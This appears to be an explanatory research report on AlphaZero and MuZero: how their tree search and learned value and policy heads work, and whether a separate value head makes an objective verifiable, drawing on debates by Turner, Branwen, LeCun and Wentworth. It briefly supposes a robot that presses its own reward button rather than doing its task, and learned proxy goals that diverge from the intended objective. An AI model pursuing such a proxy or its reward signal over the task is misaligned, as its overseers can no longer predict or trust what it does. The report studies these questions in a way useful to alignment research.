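# Search and learned value functions in AlphaZero and MuZero: does locating the objective make it verifiable?

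## How AlphaZero chooses a move and how it is trained

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters, plays millions of games against itself, and adjusts the network based on those games. DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company in London, first described the algorithm in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published in *Science*, reported fuller tests, including a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion,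 and 61% against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Its successor, MuZero (2019), reached the same strength without being given the rules, by learning its own model of the game.

Before AlphaZero, the strongest chess programs scored positions with a formula that people wrote. The 2016 version of Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, computes a list of features for each position, such as the worth of the pieces on the board, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products: $v(s,w)=\phi(s)^{\top}w$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of features of position $s$ and $w$ is the list of weights. Anyone can read the list to see what the program counts as a good position. AlphaZero has no such list. People wrote its search procedure, which looks ahead through possible continuations, but it scores positions with a neural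 network whose parameters were set by training rather than by hand.

### What the network computes

The input is the position, in a form that follows the board. For chess it consists of 119 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid of numbers. Fourteen planes record one position: six for the pieces of the player to move, six for the opponent's pieces, two for repetitions. The current position and the seven before it therefore fill 112 planes, and the last seven hold the colour of the player to move, the castling rights and two move counters. From this the network computes two things at once:

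$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_{\theta}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $f_{\theta}$ the network and $\theta$ its parameters. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds one probability for each move. In the chess version it covers 4,672 conceivable moves; the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The number $v$ estimates the expected result for the player to move, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

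An expected result does not determine the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. A value of 0.4 fits both a position from which the player wins seven games in ten and loses three, and one from which the player wins four and draws six.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) describe the structure of the chess network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Its main part, the torso, is a stack of 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers called activations. A small policy head computes $\mathbf{p}$ from the last block's activations, and a small value head computes $v$ from the same activations.

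AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used two separate networks for these jobs, and DeepMind (2017) described combining them as new in AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared the two designs on the same training games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but results more accurately, and it added around 600 points of playing strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. They attributed the gain partly to greater computational efficiency, but more to the torso having to learn a representation that serves both tasks. So one can detach the value head and examine it, but nearly all of the computation that leads to $v$ also leads to $\mathbf{p}$.

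### One simulation, from the root and back

AlphaZero chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Older versions of MCTS scored a position by playing random games from it to the end, which is where "Monte Carlo" comes from. AlphaZero uses the value head instead. The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. For every move $a$ from a position $s$ in the tree, the program stores three numbers: a prior probability $P(s,a)$ from the policy head, a visit count $N(s,a)$, and a mean value $Q(s,a)$. The mean value is the average of all the estimates found so far below that move, from the viewpoint of the player who makes it.

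One pass from the root to a new position and back is a simulation. It begins with selection. At each position on the way down, the program follows the move with the highest score, where

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c \cdot P(s,a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position itself. The first term is high for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is high for moves with a large prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the visits to a move accumulate, so the priors dominate an early search and the estimates a long one. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. In practice it grows a little. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, who took over AlphaZero's constants for MuZero's board games, give it as $1.25 + \log\frac{N(s)+19653}{19652}$.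 That is 1.25 at the start and about 1.29 after 800 visits, close enough to a constant for most purposes.

The descent stops at a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree. If the game has not ended there, the program expands the leaf. It calls the network once, attaches the legal moves with their priors from the policy head, and sets each move's $N$ and $Q$ to zero. The initial $Q$ is a small design choice by the engineers. Zero is the value of a draw on a scale from −1 to +1, but the value of a loss on the scale from 0 to 1 that Schrittwieser and colleagues assume for two-player games.

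The same call to the network yields the estimate $v$ for the leaf. If the game is over at the leaf (a terminal position, such as checkmate), AlphaZero uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate.

Last comes the backup. The program carries the estimate back up the path and works it into the average of every move along the way:

$$Q \leftarrow \frac{N \cdot Q + v}{N + 1}, \qquad N \leftarrow N + 1$$

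The sign of $v$ has to alternate along the path, because what is good for one player is bad for the other. Suppose White is to move at the root and the path consists of a White move and a Black reply. White is then to move at the leaf, where the value head gives +0.3 for White. The search adds −0.3 to the total for Black's reply and +0.3 to the total for White's move. If White's move had four visits and a mean of 0.2, it now has five visits and a mean of 0.22. Because the sign alternates, the search favors moves that score well for whichever player is to move.

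In AlphaZero, $Q$ is a mean, whereas earlier chess programs used alpha-beta search, an efficient way to compute a position's minimax value. This value is the result if both sides always pick the move with the best score for them. Silver and colleagues argue that minimax passes the largest of a neural network's stray errors up to the root, while averaging over many positions tends to cancel them.

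After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits. It uses visits rather than the value estimate $Q$ because a high $Q$ can rest on the evaluation of a single position, whereas a move collects many visits only if its score stays high over many rounds of selection. Silver and colleagues print snapshots of one search from the Stockfish match, taken after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. In that search, the program considers one pawn move, c6, and eventually plays another, d5.

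The clearest evidence of how much the search contributes overall comes from AlphaGo Zero, which has the same design. In Silver and colleagues' tournament, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when it simply played the move to which the policy head gave the highest probability.

### Two moves and five simulations

A toy example shows how the parts interact. The player at the root has two legal moves, A with a prior of 0.6 and B with a prior of 0.4. We set $c = 1$, count the root as visited once before the first simulation, and give unvisited moves a $Q$ of 0. From the root player's viewpoint, the value head gives +0.1 for the position after A and +0.5 for the position after B. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume every later visit to a move returns the same estimate as the first, though in a real search later visits go deeper and find new positions.

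| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move selected | Visits to A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.566 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.846 | B | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.767 | B | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 0.771 | 0.724 | A | 2 and 3 |

In the first simulation neither move has a value estimate, so the search picks A, which has the higher prior. In the second, A scores 0.1 + 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.524 and the unvisited B scores 0.4 × √2 = 0.566, so the search picks B. B's value estimate is good, so the search picks it in the next two simulations as well. By the fifth, B's exploration term has shrunk enough that the search returns to A. B then has three of the five visits, so the program plays B.

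Now let the value head give −0.1 for the position after B, and leave everything else as it was.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move selected | Visits to A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.566 | B | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.620 | 0.246 | A | 2 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.300 | A | 3 and 1 |
| 5 | 0.435 | 0.347 | A | 4 and 1 |

The program plays A. The move differs between the two tables because one number from the value head differs. The code, the rules of the game and both priors are the same.

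If B gives checkmate, the search uses the rules' score of +1 instead of an estimate, so the value head has no influence on B's score. A then gets one visit and B gets four. If the estimates are the original +0.1 for A and +0.5 for B, but the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, all five simulations go to A. The search would not try B until its thirteenth simulation, so it never uses B's better estimate.

### Training on its own games

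AlphaZero's training runs two processes side by side. One plays games, and the other fits the network to them.

In the games, the program makes the moves for both sides, each after a full search. The version that McGrath and colleagues studied runs 800 simulations per move. For the first thirty plies (a ply is one move by one player), it picks moves at random, favoring those with more visits, and after that it plays the most visited move. It also adds noise to the priors. The random choice and the noise keep games from repeating each other, and the noise also gives moves with a low prior an occasional trial. For every position, the program stores the position $s$, the search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which derive from the visit counts at the root, and, once the game is over, the result $z$ from the viewpoint of the player to move. If White wins, $z$ is +1 for positions with White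 to move and −1 for those with Black to move.

The second process draws batches of stored positions and changes the parameters $\theta$, by gradient descent, so as to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the result and the value head's estimate, $v$. Minimizing it pushes $v$ toward the average result. If positions of a certain kind led to seven wins and three losses, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the mean result, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

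The second term, $-\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$, measures how far the policy head's probabilities are from the search's. In the first table above, the priors for A and B were 0.6 and 0.4, and the visits were 2 and 3, or 0.4 and 0.6 as proportions. The term is 0.754 with the old priors and reaches its minimum, 0.673, when the priors equal the search probabilities. Training therefore moves the policy head towards B. With the estimates in the second table, it would have moved it towards A. The result $z$ does not appear in this term. Training fits the policy head to the search's probabilities, which depend on the value head's estimates, so the policy head's probabilities at any time partly reflect earlier value estimates.

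The third term keeps the parameters small to prevent the network from fitting chance patterns in the training games (overfitting). Its $c$ is a different constant from the one in the selection formula.

AlphaZero's training repeats a cycle that Silver and colleagues describe, for AlphaGo Zero, as improvement and evaluation. Search usually picks stronger moves than the policy head alone, so training the policy head to imitate the search improves it. The value head learns from the results of games played with search, which show how good positions are for a player of that strength. The better network then improves the search, and the cycle repeats. In the 2017 paper, the chess run used 44 million games and 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each, and took about nine hours on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

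AlphaZero's training target depends on more than the rules of the game. First, $z$ records how games between copies of AlphaZero ended, so a position that is theoretically lost gets a high value if the current program always wins from it against itself. Second, the rules of chess do not settle every game. Engineers capped the length of games, and Silver and colleagues scored chess and shogi games that ran over as draws. In the training run of McGrath and colleagues, the cap was 512 plies, and in 80% of the games a side resigned as soon as the program estimated its expected score at 5% or less. The value estimate decided when play stopped in those games, so the network being trained influenced its own training target. The other 20% ran to the end, which limits the damage that mistaken resignations could do.

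AlphaZero's training games cover a tiny fraction of possible chess positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, puts the number of positions at about $10^{47}$. Even with a few hundred positions per game, 44 million games contain only about $10^{10}$. For almost every position that could arise, $v$ is therefore an extrapolation from other positions, and the loss function does not directly constrain it.

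### Which parts people wrote, and where an objective could sit

For a system this strong, AlphaZero has an unusually clear division between what the engineers supplied and what training produced. Silver and colleagues list all the game-specific knowledge they supplied: the grid form of inputs and outputs, perfect knowledge of the rules, the encoding of special rules such as castling, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the noise), and the cap on game length. The table adds the general machinery to this list.

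| Part | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Legal moves, end of the game, result | Engineers, who coded the rules |
| Selection formula, constant $c$, starting value of $Q$, averaging, choice by visit count | Engineers |
| Layout of the network, loss function, number of simulations, noise, length cap, resignation threshold | Engineers |
| Parameters of the torso | Training |
| Value head: which positions get a high $v$ | Training |
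| Policy head: which moves get a high prior | Training |

If someone asks what AlphaZero is trying to achieve, there are four places in this machinery to point at.

- The rule for the result. It assigns −1, 0 or +1 to a finished game, and everything the network learns goes back to it. Engineers wrote it and anyone can read it. In a match, though, its role is small until the search comes near the end of the game.
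- Terminal positions in the search tree. Here the rule for the result enters the choice of a move directly, as in the variation with the checkmate. In a chess opening, a search of 800 simulations will rarely reach one.
- The value head. It scores every other leaf, and the two tables differ in nothing else. It is the obvious candidate for an objective module, a separable part of a system whose output the rest of the system tries to make high. Its content came from training.
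- The policy head. On paper it only steers the search. But moves that it starves of visits never get a fair estimate, and because it learns from the search, it has absorbed preferences of its own.

A reader who fully understands the search code knows that AlphaZero will generally head for positions with a high $v$. In the toy case, this is not enough to tell whether the program plays A or B. The reader also needs the estimate for the position after B, which settles the choice only for this position. Verifying an objective takes more, because it means establishing what a system pursues well enough to predict its choices in situations that nobody has tested.

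In AlphaZero, and with some complications in MuZero, an observer can identify the part that contains the objective. The rest of this report is about whether that makes the objective verifiable or only shifts the difficulty to interpreting a network output.

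## Does AlphaZero aim at winning, or at what its value head has learned?

Alex Turner and Gwern Branwen argued over this question in the comments under Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Turner is an AI alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, and Branwen is an independent writer on AI. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from a numerical signal called reward. AlphaZero's reward is the game result, which arrives only at the end. Turner and Branwen agree about how the program works, but Branwen holds that it pursues the game result, while Turner holds that it pursues whatever its value head has learned to score highly. That could be winning, or something that went along with winning in the training games.

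In the essay, Turner rejects as nonsense Nick Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* (2014) that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. He writes that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls how strongly each training step changes the parameters, and that nobody has yet used reinforcement learning to train a system that intentionally seeks reward. AlphaZero looks like a counterexample because its search picks moves for their expected result.

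### Turner's case against reading goals off the reward

An earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is a reward optimizer if it would rather press the button itself and leave the trash where it is. Turner argues that training generally won't produce such agents, because reward changes the parameters so that the computations behind the rewarded behavior become more likely to run again. If the robot's computations were about trash, training strengthens its dispositions about trash.

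Turner argues that selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek it, because training selects just as much for everything that accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. He expects a trained agent to settle on seeking some "historical correlate of reward" before it would learn to seek reward.

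It is unclear how much of this applies to AlphaZero. In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a program's behavior directly from its rewards and do not look ahead with a model of the environment. AlphaZero does look ahead, using the exact rules of the game. In the essay itself, Turner says he had also considered a few model-based methods and thought the key lessons were general, though the setup would affect which values an agent acquires.

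The training formulas differ in a way that matters here. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, the change to the parameters is

$$\Delta\theta \propto R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The reward only scales the step. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, in the same direction, and no part of the network has to represent $R$. For AlphaZero's value head, the squared-error term of the loss gives

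$$\Delta\theta \propto (z - v)\,\nabla_\theta v$$

Here training fits the output $v$ to the reward, which is the game result $z$, and the update shrinks to zero as $v$ approaches $z$. AlphaZero's search then steers towards high values of $v$. Turner's description of reward as only a control on the size of updates therefore does not fit this case. His point about correlates still holds, because the loss constrains $v$ only on positions from the training games. A head that computes the chance of winning has the same loss as one that computes something else if the two quantities agree on those positions.

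Chess also closes most of the gap between reward and task. The robot can get its button pressed without cleaning the floor, but in chess the reward is for winning, and no legal move tampers with the score. In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that an agent would learn to care about the task instead of the reward unless the two matched perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. AlphaZero comes close to meeting it, except where its engineers took shortcuts. Under the resignation rule used in training, for example, a copy of AlphaZero could earn +1 by reaching a position that the network it shared with its opponent evaluated as won, even if that evaluation was wrong.

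So the disagreement about AlphaZero is about whether the program pursues winning or a stand-in for winning. It has little to do with reward in the sense of a button or a stored number.

### Branwen's case: the network as a cache

Branwen thought it odd to make a general claim about reward and then treat AlphaZero as an exception, since he expects any capable system to plan. His argument starts from the search. Each simulation extends the tree, and with enough simulations the tree contains the whole game. Every line then ends in a terminal position scored by the rules, so the value head's mistakes no longer matter. On this view, the network saves time. It stores an approximation of what a much longer search would return, as a cache stores earlier results, and adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes. The value head's estimates also come from game results, and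 training continues to correct them.

He also offers a behavioral sign. Go programs built on MCTS were known for giving up stones or territory when ahead, to make a narrow win safer, and for taking big risks when behind. In Go, a half-point win counts as a full win, and these programs averaged wins and losses without regard to the margin. A program that valued territory for itself would have kept it.

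That is good evidence that these programs did not pursue territory, but it does not help much in choosing between Branwen and Turner. Training also fits the value head to wins and losses, so a well-trained head would produce the same sacrifices in a program that never encountered a terminal position. The older MCTS programs scored positions by playing random games to the end and had no learned evaluator, so their behavior can't be evidence about one. The sacrifices do show that the choice of which quantity to average visibly affects play. KataGo, a later Go program, maximizes a mix of the win rate and a function of the score difference, so it has a reason to keep territory that AlphaZero would give up.

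The argument from unlimited search is stronger, and one can say fairly exactly what it depends on. Suppose $N$ simulations have passed through a move, and $m$ of them ended in terminal positions with a mean result of $\bar z$. The value head scored the others, with a mean of $\bar v$. The move's value in the search is then

$$Q = \frac{m}{N}\,\bar z + \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)\bar v$$

The rules of the game have the weight $m/N$, and the value head has the rest.

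Suppose White can capture the queen, but Black then has a forced mate. The value head gives +0.6 to every position after the capture except the checkmate itself, which scores −1. A quieter move has a value of +0.1. If 10 of 100 simulations through the capture reach the checkmate, the capture's value is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.44, still well above the quiet move's. It drops below 0.1 once more than 31 of the 100 simulations reach the mate. That share tends to rise with further search because the selection formula also favors Black's best replies, and the mate is one of them. The section on how far search corrects a wrong value estimate discusses how fast it rises.

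Turner agrees that, in the limiting case, a program that searched to the end of the game and scored each leaf with the reward would be optimizing the reward. He denies that AlphaZero is that program, because most of what he calls its optimization power comes from a learned evaluator at the leaves. In terms of the formula, he is saying that $m/N$ is small. He is clearly right about chess openings, but Branwen's description fits better in an endgame a few moves from mate. The same program, with the same parameters, moves from the first case towards the second during a game.

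Branwen's remark that training goes on correcting the value head is true during a training run, but not of the program that plays a match, because its parameters no longer change. If that program misevaluates a type of position, it will keep doing so, though a later network may do better.

*Reward is not the optimization target* had already discussed a similar argument. Value iteration, a classical method, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly updates each value using those of neighboring states. Theorems guarantee that it ends with a policy that collects as much reward as possible, provided it covers every state. Turner objects that agents in the real world do not explore like that, because one that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. A chess program can lose millions of games unharmed, but it can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.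 Even in Connect Four and Chomp, where researchers can compute exact answers, *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) found that the standard algorithm plays strongly but not perfectly.

### A false belief or a different goal?

Both sides accept that the value head makes mistakes. Branwen reasonably asks why misjudging a leaf should mean that the system does not care about winning. A person who misjudges a chess position still wants to win. For Turner, a network that consistently overrates a certain kind of position may simply be one that steers towards such positions.

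In a variant of the captured-queen example, the outcome is uncertain. From positions in which White has captured the queen but exposed its own king, White wins 20% of games and loses 80%, so the mean result is −0.6. The value head gives +0.6, and the program plays toward such positions. We could say that it aims at winning and overestimates its chances, putting them at 80%, or that it puts its chances correctly at 20% and adds a bonus of 1.2 for having captured the queen. Both descriptions give an estimate of +0.6, and the search receives only that estimate from the value head, so the visit counts and the chosen move are also the same, at any number of simulations.

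This is a general problem. We can write any value estimate as an expected worth,

$$v(s) = \sum_{o} p(o\mid s)\,u(o,s)$$

where $o$ runs over win, draw and loss, $p$ is the probability that the program supposedly gives to each, and $u$ is what it would be worth in that position. If we fix the worth at +1, 0 and −1, some choice of probabilities reproduces any $v$ between −1 and +1. If we fix the probabilities at their true values, some choice of worths does the same. A complete list of the value head's estimates for every chess position would therefore not tell us which description is right.

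With people, we settle such cases by giving them information. A player who wants to win will leave the queen alone once we show her that taking it allows mate in three, while someone who collects queens will take it anyway. The nearest experiment with AlphaZero is to raise the number of simulations until the search finds the mate. The program will then tend to leave the queen alone, but this may not show that it had only been mistaken.

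But the engineers fixed the outcome of this experiment when they wrote the search, because a checkmate gets its score from the rules. The head's output is also limited to between −1 and +1, so no bonus for queens can lift a position above a delivered checkmate or make up for a suffered one. The search would overrule a head that gave such a bonus just as it overrules a mistaken one. The experiment therefore supports Branwen on the program as a whole, since the result determines the choice where the search reaches the end of the game, but it provides no evidence about the head.

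Further training also does not show whether the value head's estimate is a belief about winning or a goal in itself. We might expect evidence to change only a belief, but AlphaZero applies the same update, proportional to $z - v$, to the same parameters in both cases. If the program plays out enough positions with a captured queen and an exposed king, its estimate for them will fall towards −0.6. This change can be described either as learning the truth about those positions or as coming to want queens less.

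A change of rules separates the result from the learned estimates more clearly. Suppose a variant of chess in which a player whose queen is captured wins at once, and suppose the engineers recode the rule for the result but leave the network unchanged. A human player who wanted to win would rethink the value of queens after learning the new rule. The value head would not adjust, because none of the network's input planes encodes the rule for the result. It would keep scoring positions by the standards of ordinary chess, while the terminal positions in the search tree would be scored by the new rule.

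Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, study the general version of this situation, in which AlphaZero agents run in an environment that may have changed since training, although the standard algorithm assumes it has not. They report that a combination of simple modifications improves performance significantly, even when the agent can do little planning. A useful test for the dispute between Turner and Branwen would measure how the agent's choice of move after such a change depends on the number of simulations. A program that switches to the new objective after only a few simulations fits Branwen's description well, while one that still protects its queen after hundreds of thousands is, for practical purposes, pursuing the old objective.

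We would have to look inside the network to say anything about the head itself. Suppose a researcher could read an accurate estimate of the result, −0.6, from the torso's activations for the positions with the exposed king, but the value head still output +0.6. The network would then contain the information that White is losing, and the value head would not be using it. That looks much more like a different goal than a false belief. If no better estimate exists anywhere in the network, a false belief is the more natural description. This second case seems more likely for positions that resemble the training games, because a head with access to a better estimate could lower its loss by using it. The loss gives us no such reason to expect the second case in unusual positions.

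### The queen as a means and as an end

For a chess player, winning is a terminal goal, one pursued for its own sake (this sense of "terminal" is unrelated to terminal positions). Capturing a queen, sheltering the king and taking control of an open file are instrumental goals, which matter because they help the player win. The terminal goal stays the same throughout the game, but instrumental goals change with the position. For example, an open file is worth much less once the rooks are gone.

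This suggests another way to examine the value head. One could take many pairs of positions that differ only in whether White has captured the queen, and check whether the gap between the head's two estimates tracks how much the capture changes the actual results. If the gap is large where the capture wins games and close to zero where Black mates anyway, the head scores the capture as a means to winning. If the gap is about the same size in every pair, the head appears to score the capture as an end in itself.

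Even so, a constant bonus would be weak evidence about what AlphaZero aims at. The scoring formula in the 2016 version of Stockfish gives White credit for an extra pawn even in positions where Black has a forced mate. This doesn't show that Stockfish aims at pawns for their own sake, because its programmers chose the features to help it win, and its search ranks checkmate above any number of pawns. However, we can ask Stockfish's programmers what the weights were for, whereas nobody can tell us that about a trained value head, for which the only intention on record is the engineers' choice of $z$ as the target.

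Capturing pieces, one of the correlates that Turner mentions, is probably too crude an example for AlphaZero. In tens of millions of games, the program must have encountered many captures that lose, and the squared error penalizes a value head that scores them highly. Any stand-in for winning that survives this training has to match winning very closely across the positions that self-play produces. Turner also allows for correlates that are "something stranger" than captures, and these are more worrying. A preference for a kind of position that almost never arises in self-play would go unpenalized in training, and no one would think to check for it. An opponent could discover it by accident or by searching for weaknesses.

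### Words and facts in the dispute

Turner and Branwen disagree partly about words. When Turner asks what AlphaZero optimizes for, he means what guides its computations when it chooses a move. Branwen means where its choices end up as search and training continue. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an earlier essay that Turner cites, makes this distinction by arguing that an agent optimized by reward need not itself be optimizing for reward. Branwen's claim that every estimate in the value head goes back to game results is compatible with Turner's claim that those estimates are nearly all that guides AlphaZero's choice at move ten. Whether "the system" includes the training process and an unlimited search budget is a choice of definition. Someone who wants to predict a particular program's moves in a particular match should probably leave both out.

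The choice between "false belief" and "different goal" is also partly a matter of wording. At a given number of simulations, the two descriptions predict the same moves. They differ in what they lead us to expect inside the network, as with the unused estimate of the result, and we can test those expectations.

Two other disagreements are factual, and general reasoning about reward does not settle them. Even if Turner and Branwen agreed on every definition, they could differ about whether 800 simulations, or a million, are enough to expose a given mistake by the value head. They could also differ about what the head has learned about positions far from its training games, where Branwen relies on later correction and Turner expects features that correlated with winning in training to stop doing so.

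Their exchange also leaves out the policy head. Both argue as if only the leaf estimates and the results at terminal positions determined the move. In the earlier toy example with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, the search never tried the better move, so it had no value estimate or game result for it. A program that loses a game this way may have an excellent value head. Attributing its error to a false belief about the position, or to a wrong goal, would overlook the low prior that the policy head gave the better move.

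AlphaZero is simpler in one respect than the systems that alignment researchers mostly worry about, because people designed its search. We know that the search exists, how it works and which number it is meant to make high. Alignment researchers use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a search process that arises inside a network through training, with an objective that nobody wrote down. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, points out that the search in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is not a mesa-optimizer, because people designed that search too. He cannot rule out that the network also contains a learned search, which would run within a single evaluation of a position. He doubts it, because a network with a planner already attached has little to gain from a second one, and this type of network may not be capable of learning one. But he concedes that training a value network on the results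 of games played with search makes a learned search somewhat more likely.

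## The case for a separate objective module, and the case against relying on it

Some researchers want AI systems to keep their objective in a known place, as AlphaZero does, because they expect such systems to be easier to check and correct. Yann LeCun proposes to build systems this way from the start. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to build a startup, AMI Labs, as Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) recounts. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, hopes to find and replace the objective inside systems that weren't built to keep it in a known place.

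Both proposals require that the objective module exists, that the rest of the system acts on its output, and that someone can write the desired target in terms the system uses internally. AlphaZero is built with such a module, and its search code acts on the value head's output, though the policy head also influences the move. A marked objective should therefore be at least as likely to help in AlphaZero as in any other system.

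### LeCun's fixed cost and trained critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent made of separate modules. A perception module turns sensor data into a representation of the current state of the world. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each of those states a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. The actor revises the sequence until the total cost is low. The agent then carries out the first action or first few, and the cycle starts again.

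The cost of a state $s$ has a fixed part and a learned part:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

The terms $IC_i$ form the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in and training never changes. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for overheating, mechanical overload, low battery and, as a kind of empathy, the pain of nearby people. The terms $TC_j$ form the critic, a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the current task.

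To train the critic, the agent stores states along with their intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, training minimizes

$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_{\tau}) \rVert^2$$

so that the critic learns to predict, from the state at time $\tau$, the intrinsic cost $\delta$ steps later. AlphaZero's value head has a loss of the same form, with the game result in place of the later cost. Most of LeCun's other modules also have a counterpart in AlphaZero.

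| LeCun's design | AlphaZero |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic cost (fixed) | Rule for the game result |
| Critic (trained) | Value head |
| World model (trained) | Rules of the game, in code |
| Search for a low-cost action sequence | MCTS |
| Policy module, which learns to imitate the results of planning | Policy head |

LeCun's design has one advantage in that the intrinsic cost applies to every state the world model predicts, whereas the rule for the game result gives no score until the game is over. If the world model predicts that a plan will overheat the robot within two seconds, a term that engineers wrote gives the plan a high cost. The critic matters most for what happens after the last predicted state.

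LeCun favors this design because engineers specify an objective instead of programming behavior directly. Programming behavior requires them to anticipate every condition, and unexpected conditions can make the programmed behavior useless. An agent with an objective can find new behavior when conditions change. He writes that the objective must be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe "by design" with language models, which depend on fine-tuning. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he also argued that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous. An agent that plans can at least reject a bad action before taking it.

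### Finding the search and replacing its target

Wentworth's proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", concerns networks that have learned to search during training. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022), he assumes that such a network contains a general-purpose search process, which can work towards many different targets, and an internal concept of something we would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Researchers would locate both and rewire the search to target the concept.

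If the method worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the possibility that a system ends up with a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. Researchers would not need to identify the old target, because the new one would replace it. Someone would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that researchers would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a misaligned system could interfere.

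The first assumption may fail. *Searching for Goals*, inspired by Wentworth's essay, examined a small reinforcement learning agent in a toy environment. It reports goal-dependent reflexes that researchers could at least partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could redirect. A result from one small agent is limited evidence about larger systems. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* challenges the second assumption, arguing that a network's concepts for the things we care about could exist and still be very fuzzy.

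The first assumption holds for AlphaZero, because the search is in the code. Suppose we want the program to keep as many of its pawns as possible. We could replace the value head with a function that counts the player's pawns, which is easy because the input has a plane for them. The search would then favor moves that lead to leaf positions with many pawns. But the count at a leaf is the same whether the pawns are safe or about to be captured. To look further ahead than the search does, the program needs an estimate of how many pawns will survive, and that estimate would have to come from training. We would then have replaced one learned value head with another that we understand no better.

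A commenter on Wentworth's essay raises a similar objection, using Stockfish as an example. Its search could in principle maximize the number of pawns, but its shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win and its table of solved endgames would be useless for this. The commenter expects that finding equally good shortcuts for the new goal would take a separate learning process. Similarly, a system that has the concept of human values would still need to learn how its actions affect them in the long run.

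Wentworth answers that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, a program can estimate the distance to the exit by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line. This works for any two points, so a new destination does not require a new shortcut. He also points out that people switch goals all the time. One of his colleagues had to find housing for thirteen people at two days' notice and, on other occasions, moderate online debates.

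For AlphaZero, the nearest equivalent would be to keep the torso and train only a new value head. The torso's activations probably contain information useful for any goal on a chessboard, such as which pieces attack which squares. Retargeting might therefore take little training, but that training would still determine which positions the new head scores highly.

### A readable formula and a value head in the same place

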